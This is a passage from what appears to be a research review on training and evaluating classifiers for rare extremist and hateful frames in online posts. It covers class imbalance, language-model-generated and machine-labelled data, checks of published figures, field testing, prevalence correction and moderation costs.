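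Guo and Chang's results show that even tasks labelled on the same posts can interfere with each other. Training on all three tasks slightly improved yes-or-no detection but lowered the other two scores by about one point compared with XLM-RoBERTa alone. They suggest that the common labels crowded out the rare ones. In Hausa, however, the shared model did better than the separate one on manifestations, scoring 0.187 against 0.122. Oguntade found that training on English and Swahili together lowered macro-F1 on yes-or-no detection by 5 to 15 points.

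### How many positives are enough

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* gives the most direct evidence of a minimum number of positive examples. On news text, BERT needed at least 25 sentences with a given label to start learning it, and performance levelled off at around 100. On biomedical text, the minimum was almost 50. Frames are probably harder to recognise than names of places and proteins, so they probably need more examples than this.

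The table lists the number of positive training posts for each of Anampiu's labels, calculated from the class weights, beside the label's F1 on validation posts. It also includes two of Meher's attack types, with their F1 on the test set.

| Label | Positive training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender or sexual, English | 60 | 0.32 |
| Religious, English | 90 | 0.60 |
| Other, English | 99 | 0.30 |
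| Religious, Swahili | 199 | 0.64 |
| Dehumanisation, English | 311 | 0.45 |
| Hijacking | 613 | 0.37 |
| Dehumanisation, Swahili | 727 | 0.32 |
| Hostage-taking behind barricades | 948 | 0.24 |

All these models were trained with class weights. There is no number of positive examples above which the scores become reliably good. Religious polarisation, with 90 examples, scored much higher than Swahili dehumanisation, with 727. Religious posts probably contain distinctive words such as the names of faiths, while dehumanisation can be expressed in many different ways.

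About 25 positive training examples is therefore a reasonable minimum. These remedies are unlikely to help with fewer than that, and a frame without typical vocabulary may need several hundred. In the eight-frame dataset, imminent war has only about 13 positive training examples, justification of violence about 14 and legitimacy about 22.

One change to the model did help below that minimum. ProtoBERT replaces BERT's final layer with a step that averages the numerical representations of a label's examples and assigns the label to words close to that average. With 15 sentences containing place names, it scored 40 points higher than BERT. It may work less well for a frame, because averaging examples as different as a vermin metaphor and a remark about disinfecting a reading room might not give a useful result.

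### What to try first

The evidence supports roughly this order:

1. Count the positive training posts for each frame. With fewer than 25, label more posts, merge the frame with a similar one, or prompt a large model. On 2,000 of Meher's attacks, Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.602 without any examples, compared with 0.580 for the fine-tuned ModernBERT, although its accuracy was ten points lower.
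2. Train an unweighted model on five folds and choose thresholds from the pooled scores. If a frame has only a few dozen positives, let it share a threshold with other rare frames.
3. Add class weights and choose the thresholds again. Weights of 5 or 10 are worth trying before the full ratio of negatives to positives.
4. If batches often contain no positives, try oversampling in place of some of the weight.
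5. Average three versions of the model trained from different random starting points, then add a different encoder.
6. Try focal loss, and then asymmetric loss, which has more settings to overfit.
7. Borrow data only if the other codebook defines the frame in nearly the same way.

Each comparison between classifiers reuses the same few positive posts, so a small gain in F1 is weak evidence of improvement. If a frame has 50 positive posts and the classifier flags 50 posts, 25 of them correctly, F1 is 0.50. Replacing one wrong flag with a correct one raises it to 0.52.

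## Adding generated or machine-labelled examples

Class weights, thresholds and ensembles make better use of the positive posts a researcher already has. To get more of them, the researcher can ask a language model to write new posts that carry the frame, or to label real posts that are still unlabelled. A model can generate posts for even the rarest frame, but a classifier trained on them may learn the model's writing style. Machine-labelled posts come from real users, but some of the labels will be wrong.

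### How the Facebook study enlarged its data

Nefriana and colleagues generated posts for their four rarest frames. They had found the Facebook groups they studied by searching for keywords over two months from October 2023, when the war between Israel and Hamas began. Two political scientists suggested the keywords, three graduate students read posts for hate speech, and one of the researchers then sorted the groups by the people they attacked. The collection covers ten years and 24 groups. More than half of its 995,716 posts contain only images or video, and others are not in English. Excluding these leaves 310,532 posts for the frame classifier.

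Half of the 940 training texts came from these groups and half from an existing collection of white supremacist posts on Stormfront. Three native English speakers labelled about 100 texts a week, met weekly to discuss unclear cases, and settled each label by majority vote. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. The paper doesn't report kappa for individual frames, so it is unclear whether agreement was lower for the rare ones.

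Because the first classifiers were only 65 to 75% accurate, Nefriana and colleagues used Llama-2 to generate new posts in four frames, giving it labelled examples and the codebook's definition of the frame. They added four generated posts for every human-written one, 424 in all, which increased the positive examples of the "imminent war or crisis" frame from 18 to 90.

Next, they fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa-large already adapted to online hate speech, separately for each frame. Its F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Llama-2, prompted with a text and the criteria for a frame, scored between 0.63 and 0.68. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 37%, or about 24 points of F1.

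No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the generated posts. Four frames received no generated posts, yet their classifiers also did much better than the first classifiers, with accuracies of 0.85 to 0.93. The "us versus them" frame had 204 positive examples both before and after the generated posts were added, and the religious frame had 51. Something other than extra positives must have raised these scores, perhaps the encoder's earlier training on hate speech or a different test set.

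### The human check

Annotators checked the generated posts in 640 trials. In each trial they saw four texts, two that Llama-2 had written for a certain frame and two that people had written in other frames. They picked the two that best fitted the frame's definition. The paper reports the share of picks that were generated posts as 0.82, 0.86 and 0.72, where random picking would give 0.50. It does not explain what the three figures refer to. They may belong to the three annotators, or to the three ideological viewpoints that the generated posts were meant to express.

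About one pick in five was a text from another frame. Nefriana and colleagues discarded generated posts that failed the check, but it is unclear how many they discarded. The trials had 1,280 slots for generated posts. If each post appeared once, the annotators rejected about two-thirds of them. If all three annotators saw every post, the trials covered about 427 different posts, and almost all of them went into the data.

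The check was also easy because none of the human-written texts in a trial was chosen to carry the frame in question. An annotator only had to notice that a generated post about a coming war fit the definition better than, say, a complaint about immigrants. A harder test would mix generated posts with human-written ones in the same frame and ask annotators to identify the generated ones. If annotators could tell them apart, a classifier probably could too.

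### Generated posts in the test set

The paper doesn't describe the mix of posts in its test sets, but anyone can work it out from the published scores. Let p be the share of test texts that carry the frame, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The classifier misses a share p(1 − R) of all the texts and wrongly flags a share pR(1 − P)/P. Together these errors make up 1 − A, so

p = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

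For imminent war, this gives p = 0.16 / 0.22, or about 0.73, which matches the earlier estimate of 23 positive texts out of 31. The same calculation gives approximate counts for the other enlarged frames. The last column shows the F1 of a program that flags every test text.

| Frame | Human-labelled positives | Generated positives | Test texts | Implied positive test texts | RoBERTa's F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
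|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent war or crisis | 18 | 72 | 31 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Justification of violence | 20 | 80 | 66 | about 47 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Legitimacy | 31 | 124 | 112 | about 79 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Heroic | 37 | 148 | 126 | about 90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

For each of these frames, the test set seems to have contained more positive texts than annotators had found in the whole dataset, probably because it included generated posts. If so, generated posts must have made up more than half of the test set's positive texts for three of the frames.

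A classifier can learn to recognise generated text instead of the frame. Suppose a test set for imminent war contains all 90 positives, 18 human-written and 72 generated, and only human-written negatives. A program that recognises only Llama-2's style would flag the 72 generated posts and miss the other 18. Its precision would be 1, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.89, although it would find none of the human-written posts about imminent war on Facebook.

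The published scores can't show whether this happened. The heroic classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88. Such a program would score roughly the same, but so could a good classifier. The imminent-war classifier found every positive text but had many false alarms, which doesn't fit the pattern unless its negatives included generated posts written for other frames.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict with one another:

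- The paper describes a test set of 15% of the data, which would be 141 of the 940 texts, but lists 339 test texts for dehumanisation, a frame for which Llama-2 wrote nothing.
- The accuracies for us versus them (0.87 on 49 texts) and victimisation (0.85 on 30) do not correspond to any whole number of right answers.
- Llama-2's accuracy of 0.51 on imminent war cannot come from the 31 texts listed for that frame, which is further evidence that the two models had different test sets.
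- Llama-2 has exactly the same four scores for legitimacy and for heroic, perhaps through a copying error.

If the listed numbers of test texts are wrong, the implied counts in the table are wrong too, but the implied shares of about 70% would still hold because they depend only on the scores.

Nefriana and colleagues also ran their experiments without fixed random seeds and reported no error bars. With so few human-written positives, a second training run might have given noticeably different scores.

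The scores for the other three enlarged frames, like those for imminent war, look much weaker at realistic prevalence. If each frame were as common as it was among the 940 texts, the implied error rates would give a precision of about 0.1 for justification of violence, 0.1 for legitimacy and 0.3 for heroic. These figures are rough because the test sets for these frames had only between about 19 and 36 negative texts. The paper argues that misclassification is unlikely to change its results much because the analysis averages over many posts. Averaging cancels random errors, but not a tendency to flag one frame too often.

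### What the classifier found on Facebook

Nefriana and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring frame for each of the 310,532 English posts, and that frame was never imminent war. If the imminent-war frame were as common in the groups as among the 940 texts, about 5,900 posts would contain it. If the classifier had flagged ordinary posts as often as it did in the test, it would have flagged about 190,000.

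The zero has several possible explanations. One is that the frame always appears alongside a stronger one, such as dehumanisation, so it never comes first. This is possible for many posts but hard to believe for all of them.

Another explanation is that the scores are not comparable. Each of the eight classifiers was trained on its own mix of positive and negative texts, so 0.8 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. The imminent-war classifier may have given many posts 0.6 or 0.7 while others regularly gave 0.95. It would then flag many posts but never have the top score.

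The classifier may also have learned Llama-2's style. It would then give low scores to nearly all real posts, and the five false alarms in the test would be generated posts from other frames. This would explain both the test result and the zero, but it relies on a guess about what was in the test set.

The opposite happened with legitimacy, which was the most common frame in many of the groups for years at a time, although annotators had found it in only 31 of the 940 texts. Even if all 31 came from the Facebook half, they would make up less than 7% of its 470 texts.

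The groups may use the frame this much, in which case the hand-labelled sample was unusual. The paper doesn't explain how the 470 Facebook texts were chosen. If the researchers picked openly hateful ones, quieter appeals to authority would be rarer in the sample than in the groups as a whole.

The classifier may simply over-report legitimacy. Its implied false-positive rate is about 30%, the second highest of the eight, and the top-frame rule assigns a frame to every post, including those that have none. One of the paper's examples supports this reading. The post accuses activists of coaching asylum seekers to lie and demands that the border be closed. The codebook's criterion for legitimacy is a link to figures, texts or symbols. The post has no obvious link of that kind and would fit victimisation or imminent crisis better.

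Nefriana and colleagues could test these explanations with their existing data by counting how many posts each classifier scores above 0.5, and by having annotators read 200 random posts labelled as legitimacy and the 200 posts with the highest imminent-war scores. Until someone does this, the paper's comparisons of how varied each group's framing is are uncertain, because the most common frame is also one of the least reliable.

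### Machine labelling

Gerard and colleagues, in their study of war bloggers, had a large model label real posts and then trained a smaller model on the labels. They call this artificial annotator alignment. The small model is cheap enough to run on millions of posts, and researchers can keep a copy of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. People label a small sample. Six annotators labelled 316 posts from Russian channels, and two annotators labelled 212 from Ukrainian ones.
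2. GPT-4o labels the same posts, and the researchers compare its labels with the majority vote of the annotators.
3. If the agreement is good enough, GPT-4o labels many more posts. It labelled 20,000, half from each side, for about 70 dollars, or roughly a third of a cent per post.
4. The researchers train smaller open models on those labels. They tried Mistral, Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Llama 3 did best.
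5. They test the small model on the posts that people labelled, which they had kept out of training.

The table shows the results for the Russian posts.

| Category | Positive posts among 316 | Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) | GPT-4o's F1 | Llama 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to culture or identity | 122 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Threats to survival or security | 62 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
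| Vilification | 164 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Explicit dehumanisation | 77 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

On the Ukrainian posts, Llama 3 scored between 0.82 and 0.89. The small model therefore scored up to nine points lower than its teacher and sometimes matched it. Both models did worst on threats to survival, the category that people agreed on least.

GPT-4o agreed with the majority vote more closely (kappa 0.75 to 0.85) than the annotators agreed with one another. This doesn't mean it is better than a person, because the majority vote of six annotators is more consistent than any one annotator's labels, and a careful human would also agree with it more often than with a colleague. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the majority of the other five.

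Llama 3's scores are hard to reconcile. If 77 of the 316 posts are dehumanising and the model labels 89% of all posts correctly, it makes about 35 errors, and its F1 for finding dehumanisation cannot exceed 0.82. The reported 0.88 is probably an average that includes the F1 for posts that are not dehumanising. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.84 for this label, but kappa cannot exceed 0.79 when accuracy on a yes-or-no label is 0.89. The figures may come from different sets of posts, so small differences between them mean little.

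Gerard and colleagues chose part of the human-labelled sample by searching for terms of abuse, so even the rarest category makes up 20% of it. The method is therefore untested on a rare frame, where its errors would matter much more. If 2% of 10,000 posts carried the frame, and the large model found 90% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag 180 posts correctly and 196 wrongly, so more than half of the positive training examples would be false. A researcher could fix this with little work by having people read only the 376 flagged posts. That would leave 180 real positives, ten times as many as Nefriana and colleagues had for imminent war, and the remaining errors would be the 20 posts that the model missed.

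The classifier also performed poorly on posts from another setting. Llama 3, trained on the Russian posts, had an F1 of 0.53 on 329 English posts from Gab. Gerard and colleagues raised this to 0.76 by describing the new setting in the model's instructions, and to 0.77 by also adjusting the threshold for each category. If they chose the thresholds on the same 329 posts, the increase from 0.76 to 0.77 is probably not a real gain.

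Studies of other tasks also found machine labels useful. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) repeated 14 classification tasks from published social science articles. Classifiers fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels performed comparably to those fine-tuned on human labels. The original data was stored in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the answers in training. A survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), describes classifiers trained on the consensus of several language models. These classifiers matched those trained on human labels and beat the individual language models on several measures.

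Labelling by consensus helps when the models make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct the mistakes they share, and prompted models tend to flag too many posts. Classifiers trained on machine labels can learn to do the same, as in the study of TikTok comments described earlier. Average scores over 14 tasks can hide this kind of error.

### Controlled tests of generated posts

To measure what generated posts contribute, a researcher has to train the same classifier with and without them and test both versions on the same human-written posts. Casula and Tonelli (2025) did this for hate speech in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*. They started with 1,000 posts from the *Measuring Hate Speech* dataset, about a quarter of them hateful, and added up to 30,000 synthetic posts from several sources.

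Some of the added examples came from simple word edits, which replace words with synonyms or insert, swap and delete words at random. The rest came from generative models, including Llama 3.1 8B in eight set-ups. Casula and Tonelli kept a generated post only if a classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts gave it the intended label. The table shows the F1 for hateful posts, averaged over five runs, for all posts and for posts about two groups with few posts in the dataset.

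| Training data | All posts | Posts about religion | Posts about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written posts | 0.652 | 0.485 | 0.545 |
| The same posts, repeated | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.555 |
| With simple word edits | 0.714 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| With posts from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 to 0.709 | 0.505 to 0.589 | 0.566 to 0.620 |

Posts generated by Llama improved scores in all eight set-ups, by one to six points, but the word edits did at least as well in nearly all of them and needed almost no resources. Llama beat the word edits only on posts about age, where scores varied by several points between runs. The amount of generated text mattered little. With one of the other generators, only about 500 hateful posts remained after filtering, and the classifier scored 0.683. In another set-up, the same generator supplied 15,000, and the classifier scored 0.652, no better than without them.

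The filter may explain part of this. It removes posts that the original classifier would get wrong, which are the most useful for training, and keeps posts similar to those the classifier already recognises.

This test started with about 250 hateful posts, so it did not examine extreme scarcity. *Text generation for dataset augmentation in security classification tasks* (2023) came closer by deleting offensive posts from a training set in stages. The advantage of adding GPT-3 text grew once fewer than 10% of the offensive posts remained, and when only 1% remained, the best classifier was one trained with GPT-3 text.

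The simple word edits did worst in that experiment. Averaged over all stages, they scored 12 to 14% below the best method, while the best GPT-3 version scored less than 1% below it and using no added text scored about 3% below. This contradicts Casula and Tonelli's result, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Word edits take minutes to run, so it makes sense to try them on the data at hand.

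*The Parrot Dilemma* (2023), which covers ten classification tasks from social science, also found that the benefit depends on scarcity. Generated examples helped in tasks with several classes, some of them very rare. They made little difference in tasks with two classes of similar size, where human labels were more useful.

Generated examples can add little when the label is common, as in polarisation detection. *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* describes a system trained with about 1,000 posts per language from GPT-4o-mini. Some were new, some paraphrased real posts, and some came in pairs that covered the same topic with and without polarisation. The developer, Pulipaka, set aside the validation posts before adding any generated text. Average F1 was 0.812 without generated posts and peaked at 0.822 when they were added at a ratio of 30%. At 50% it was 0.819, and the score for Khmer fell by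 6.4%. The paper reports gains of 2 to 3%, probably because Pulipaka picked the best ratio for each language afterwards.

Naseem and colleagues report that about 38% of the teams in that competition used some form of augmentation, and conclude that no single method dominates. The three strongest teams attributed their results to other factors, such as how their model produced its answers, how they combined several models, or how they chose thresholds.

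The most favourable recent result comes from *PersonaHate* (November 2026). Small models trained on its synthetic hate speech did well on other researchers' datasets and came close to much larger, prompted commercial models. This is a strong test, because a model that had learned only the generator's style should fail on those datasets. But the result concerns hate speech in general, which is easier to detect than a narrow frame.

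Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, replaced real posts with rewritten versions. Training on synthetic data seemed to improve results on other datasets. Nobody could find the original posts online from the rewritten ones, which would let researchers share training data without exposing the original posters.

Companies train their models not to write extremist frames, a problem that these tests mostly avoid. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reports that generated abuse often reflects each model's safety limits and biases. Models tend not to produce some categories of harm, and the sentiment of their output is skewed. Generated posts that justify violence may therefore be milder or vaguer than real ones, and a classifier trained on them would learn the mild version. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of generated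 cyberbullying dialogues, describes earlier findings as mixed on whether generated data can match real data. No published test seems to measure the effect of generated posts on a frame with fewer than 25 human-written examples.

### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to test only on posts that people wrote and labelled. Researchers should set these posts aside before generating anything, because a generated post modelled on a test post, especially a paraphrase, leaks information about the test set into the training data.

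Testing on human-written posts is hard with 18 positive examples. One solution is to divide them into five folds and, for each fold, generate new text from the other four only. Every human-written positive then serves once as a test post. The result is still imprecise. If the classifier finds 14 of the 18, its recall is 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.91. But this recall measures how well the classifier finds human-written positives, unlike an F1 of 0.90 on mostly generated ones.

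Generated posts also need a check for duplicates. Pulipaka turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and discarded any generated post too similar to another generated post or to a real training post. He also removed posts that revealed their label. Researchers should compare generated posts with the test posts in the same way.

Some further precautions are cheap:

- Generate posts without the frame as well as posts with it, on the same topics, so that the model's style is no clue to the label. Casula and Tonelli and Pulipaka both did this.
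- Train the classifier with and without the generated posts, several times each, and report both results with their spread.
- Include the simple baselines, which are repeating the real posts and editing their words.
- Have people read a sample of the generated posts next to real ones in the same frame.
- Mark every generated post as such in the dataset, so that later users don't mistake it for evidence of what extremists write.

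Researchers should also restrict access to generated posts. A file of several hundred fluent texts that glorify violence could be posted as propaganda, and other researchers may then collect the texts as real posts. Nefriana and colleagues publish their model, code and aggregate statistics but withhold the Facebook posts, partly because Meta's rules require it. The same policy would suit generated posts and their prompts, with access on request for researchers who want to check the work, as Riabi and colleagues arranged for their radicalisation data.

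## Testing the classifier on the posts it will meet

A classifier's score on held-back posts shows how well it handles posts like those in its training data. Its performance on posts from the platform where it will be used can be very different. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same hate speech detectors on the synthetic HateCheck sentences, on academic datasets, and on random tweets from a single day. Average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets.

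Part of that drop occurs because hateful posts are much rarer in the random tweets than in HateCheck. A program that ranks posts at random has an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is about two-thirds in HateCheck and 0.7% in the random tweets. The detectors therefore still did about 13 times better than chance on real tweets, but an analyst would have to work with an average precision of 9%.

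### A field test in steps

A field test measures the classifier under the conditions of its intended use.

1. Draw a random sample of posts from the target platform, without keywords.
2. Run the classifier on it with the thresholds already fixed.
3. Have several people label the sample from the codebook. They should not know the classifier's scores, because someone who knows that a program flagged a post may look harder for a reason to agree.
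4. Calculate precision and recall for each frame, with confidence intervals.
5. Estimate how common each frame really is.
6. Repeat the test every few months and after any major event.

Each new round of labelling should include some posts from the previous one. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites evidence that people's judgments of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. Relabelling old posts distinguishes changes in the annotators' judgments from changes in the posts.

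When a frame is rare, a random sample contains too few positive examples. It takes less labeling to sample flagged and unflagged posts at different rates and then scale up the counts. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 posts. Annotators label 400 of the flagged posts and find the frame in 60, so precision is 0.15 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.19) and about 300 of the flagged posts carry the frame. They also label 4,000 of the 98,000 unflagged posts and find the frame in four, which scales up to 98 missed posts. Recall is then 300 / 398, or 0.75.

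The recall estimate is weak because it depends on only four missed posts. The interval around that count corresponds to between 38 and 252 missed posts on the whole platform, which puts recall between 0.54 and 0.89, before allowing for the uncertainty in the figure of 300. Still, a random sample of 4,400 posts would have contained only about 18 with the frame.

For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) took 500 random Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022, and another 500 per year spread evenly over the range of an existing classifier's scores. This yields more hateful and borderline tweets than random sampling alone, but a classifier's results on such a sample reflect its performance on the platform only after reweighting.

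### Correcting the count

The number of flagged posts is a poor estimate of how many carry a frame, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If p is the true prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the flagged share of all posts is

s = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a field test found a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the classifier flags 3.4% of this month's posts. The estimated prevalence of the frame is (0.034 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or 2.1%. If the classifier flags 4.1% next month, the estimate is 3.1%. The flagged share has grown by about a fifth but the estimated prevalence by about half, because the false alarms stay nearly constant.

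The correction is sensitive to f. If the 2% came from 98 false alarms among 4,900 posts without the frame, its interval is 1.6 to 2.4%, and the first month's estimate could be from 1.4 to 2.6%. Counting the frame directly in the 5,000 labelled posts would have given a slightly narrower range. The correction is therefore mainly useful for the months between field tests, and only while r and f stay the same. If the flagged share falls below f, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which means the error rates have changed or the frame is too rare for this classifier to measure.

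Prevalence also depends on the definition of hate speech. *HateDay* included attacks on political groups and found hate speech in 1.0% of German tweets. In their 2026 audit of the same day's tweets, Tonneau and colleagues followed Twitter's own policy, which did not protect political groups, and found 0.25%.

### The reviewers' load

If people check every flagged post, the threshold determines how many reviewers a platform needs. The example below assumes a platform with 100,000 posts a day and a frame that appears in 0.3% of them. The error rates are invented, but the working conditions come from the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, who assumed that three people review each post, each reads 100 posts an hour for eight hours, and an hour of work costs 20 dollars.

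| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,985 | 499 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Reviewers needed | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost per day | $3,153 | $389 |

The number of reviewers needed is three times the number of flagged posts, divided by 800. At the high threshold, finding a post with the frame costs about $2.60. Lowering the threshold finds 120 more of these posts at about $23 each, and reviewers then see about 18 posts without the frame for every one with it.

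Real classifiers may do worse. In the audit, reviewers would have had to read the top 3.2% of tweets to see half of the hateful ones. At that rate, matching the recall of the high threshold in the table would take 12 reviewers reading 3,200 posts out of 100,000.

### An audit of Twitter

The audit examined both what Twitter removed and what it could have removed. Tonneau and colleagues drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 540,000 in all. They chose two-thirds at random and the rest in a way that favoured tweets with many early reactions. Three people labelled each tweet, and five months later the researchers checked which were still online.

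They estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day, with an interval of 202,000 to 250,000. The interval covers only sampling error, because data from a single day cannot show how much the number varies from day to day.

Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hateful tweets and 8.2% of the others. After adjusting for other characteristics of the tweets and accounts, the researchers found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely to. For hateful tweets, the difference was at most about three points. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but the random language samples contained only 60 violent tweets, too few to detect a modest difference.

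No available classifier was accurate enough to use alone. The average precision of the best one for each language, usually Google's Perspective API, ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. GPT-5.1, prompted with a definition of hate speech, reached high recall only at very low precision.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which classifiers rank tweets and people review those at the top. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of the company's 2021 revenue, or 2.6% if one person reviewed each tweet instead of three. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets, whether or not anyone saw them, would cost 16.6% of revenue. Reducing exposure is cheaper because two-thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, while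 the 11% with the most reactions got 80% of the total.

The exposure figures are probably optimistic. The simulation ranks tweets partly by their reactions in the first ten minutes, then counts those reactions as prevented. Real moderators would see those reactions only after they had happened, so the exposure they could prevent depends on how well early reactions predict later ones. The cost figures include only wages.

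### Other platforms, ideologies and languages

Classifiers often lose much of their accuracy on a new platform. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) attributes this to features specific to the training data, such as particular slurs, which may be less common elsewhere.

The largest measured drops in performance come from related tasks. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026), classifiers of mental health posts had an AUC of 0.98 on their own dataset, but about 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Their labels were stand-ins for clinical diagnoses, so differences in labelling may explain part of the drop. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites an earlier finding that classifiers of political leaning were over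 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but only about 65% on ordinary users.

In *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on posts from sites such as Stormfront. They filtered the posts by topic and treated all 118,842 that remained as white supremacist. As counterexamples they used ordinary posts, articles and chats on similar subjects, along with anti-racist writing. A classifier could learn to tell these collections apart by recognising the platform, so they tested theirs on posts that people had labelled within the same platforms.

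On one set of labelled tweets, a classifier trained only on human-labelled data had an AUC of 0.93 when its training data included tweets from that set, and 0.85 when it did not. Adding the larger collection to the training data raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.89. On quotations from printed propaganda, which none of the classifiers had trained on, the larger collection raised AUC from 0.69 to 0.89. An older classifier trained on only one Twitter dataset also scored 0.89 on these quotations.

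Few studies directly measure how much a classifier's performance drops from one ideology to another. When Gerard and colleagues moved their classifier from Russian war channels to Gab, its F1 fell to 0.53, but the platform and the language changed along with the ideology.

Differences between languages can be just as large. In the Twitter audit, the best average precision was 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish, which Perspective API does not support, although hateful tweets were nearly as common in Turkish. The definition of hate also matters. An open-source classifier reached an average precision of 0.31 on Nigerian tweets in *HateDay*, but no classifier exceeded 0.05 in the audit, which used a narrower definition and had only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets.

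### Other years

Language changes fast in extremist communities. Talat and colleagues note that Incel.is, a misogynist forum, changed its terms and conditions 18 times in March 2022. According to *HALTT* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that hate speech classifiers perform much worse on posts from a different period than their training data. In *Hatevolution* (2025), most language models got worse at detecting hateful posts between 2017 and 2022 and better at recognising harmless ones.

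Bokaei and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023, another fine-tuned on part of their own dataset with tweets from every year, and GPT-5 with only a prompt. The table gives F1 scores for some of the years.

| Year of the test tweets | Trained on 2020 to early 2023 | Trained on all years | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
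| 2014 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 2018 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 2022 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The early tweets must be harder to classify, so distance in time can't explain all of the 30-point drop in the first column. GPT-5, which had no labelled tweets from any year, also did far worse on the early tweets, and training on all years recovered only 6 to 12 points for 2013 to 2015. The early tweets have a more varied vocabulary, and fewer of them are hateful. Judging by the published shares, about 180 of the 1,000 tweets in the earliest year are hateful, compared with 480 in the peak year. A researcher who sees a score fall over time should check whether the mix of posts has changed before attributing the drop to the classifier.

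Classifiers usually lose performance gradually, but an event can cause a sudden drop. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) cites a study of opinions about vaccines in which outdated classifiers lost about 20% of their performance in early 2020, when the Covid pandemic became world news. A classifier trained to find talk of an imminent war would face a similar risk on the day a war began, so a fixed schedule of field tests is not enough.

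### A search that two models had checked

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis searched 200,000 random documents from the Dolma training collection. They prompted four open models with three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition concerns ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy rights or democracy. J. M. Berger, an extremism researcher, defines extremism as the belief that one's group cannot succeed without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid, a terrorism scholar, lists traits such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and authoritarian.

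Llama 3.3 selected 1,356 texts under Berger's definition, but GPT-4o mini, which checked every selection, confirmed only 286. When a text could meet any of the three definitions, Llama selected 1,262, fewer than under Berger's definition alone, which could not happen if it applied the definitions consistently. Gemma 4 selected the fewest texts under Berger's definition, 301, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 176 of them.

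Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 texts that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had accepted, ten for each definition.

| What the text was | British government | Berger | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist narrative | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate speech without one | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| News article | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Violent or fiercely partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Local politics, unclear without context | 1 | 0 | 3 |
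| Text that makes extreme ideas seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 30 texts were extremist, a precision of 0.33 (interval 0.19 to 0.51), and every definition let in some texts that were not extremist. Human review was therefore still needed even after a second model checked the first. The sample is too small to rank the definitions, and because there was only one reader, the test did not measure how often another expert would have disagreed.

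Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or one in 2,000, were extremist or hateful. They multiplied the number of flagged texts by precision. A full correction would also divide by recall, which they could not measure, so they call the estimate a lower bound.

### False alarms and who bears them

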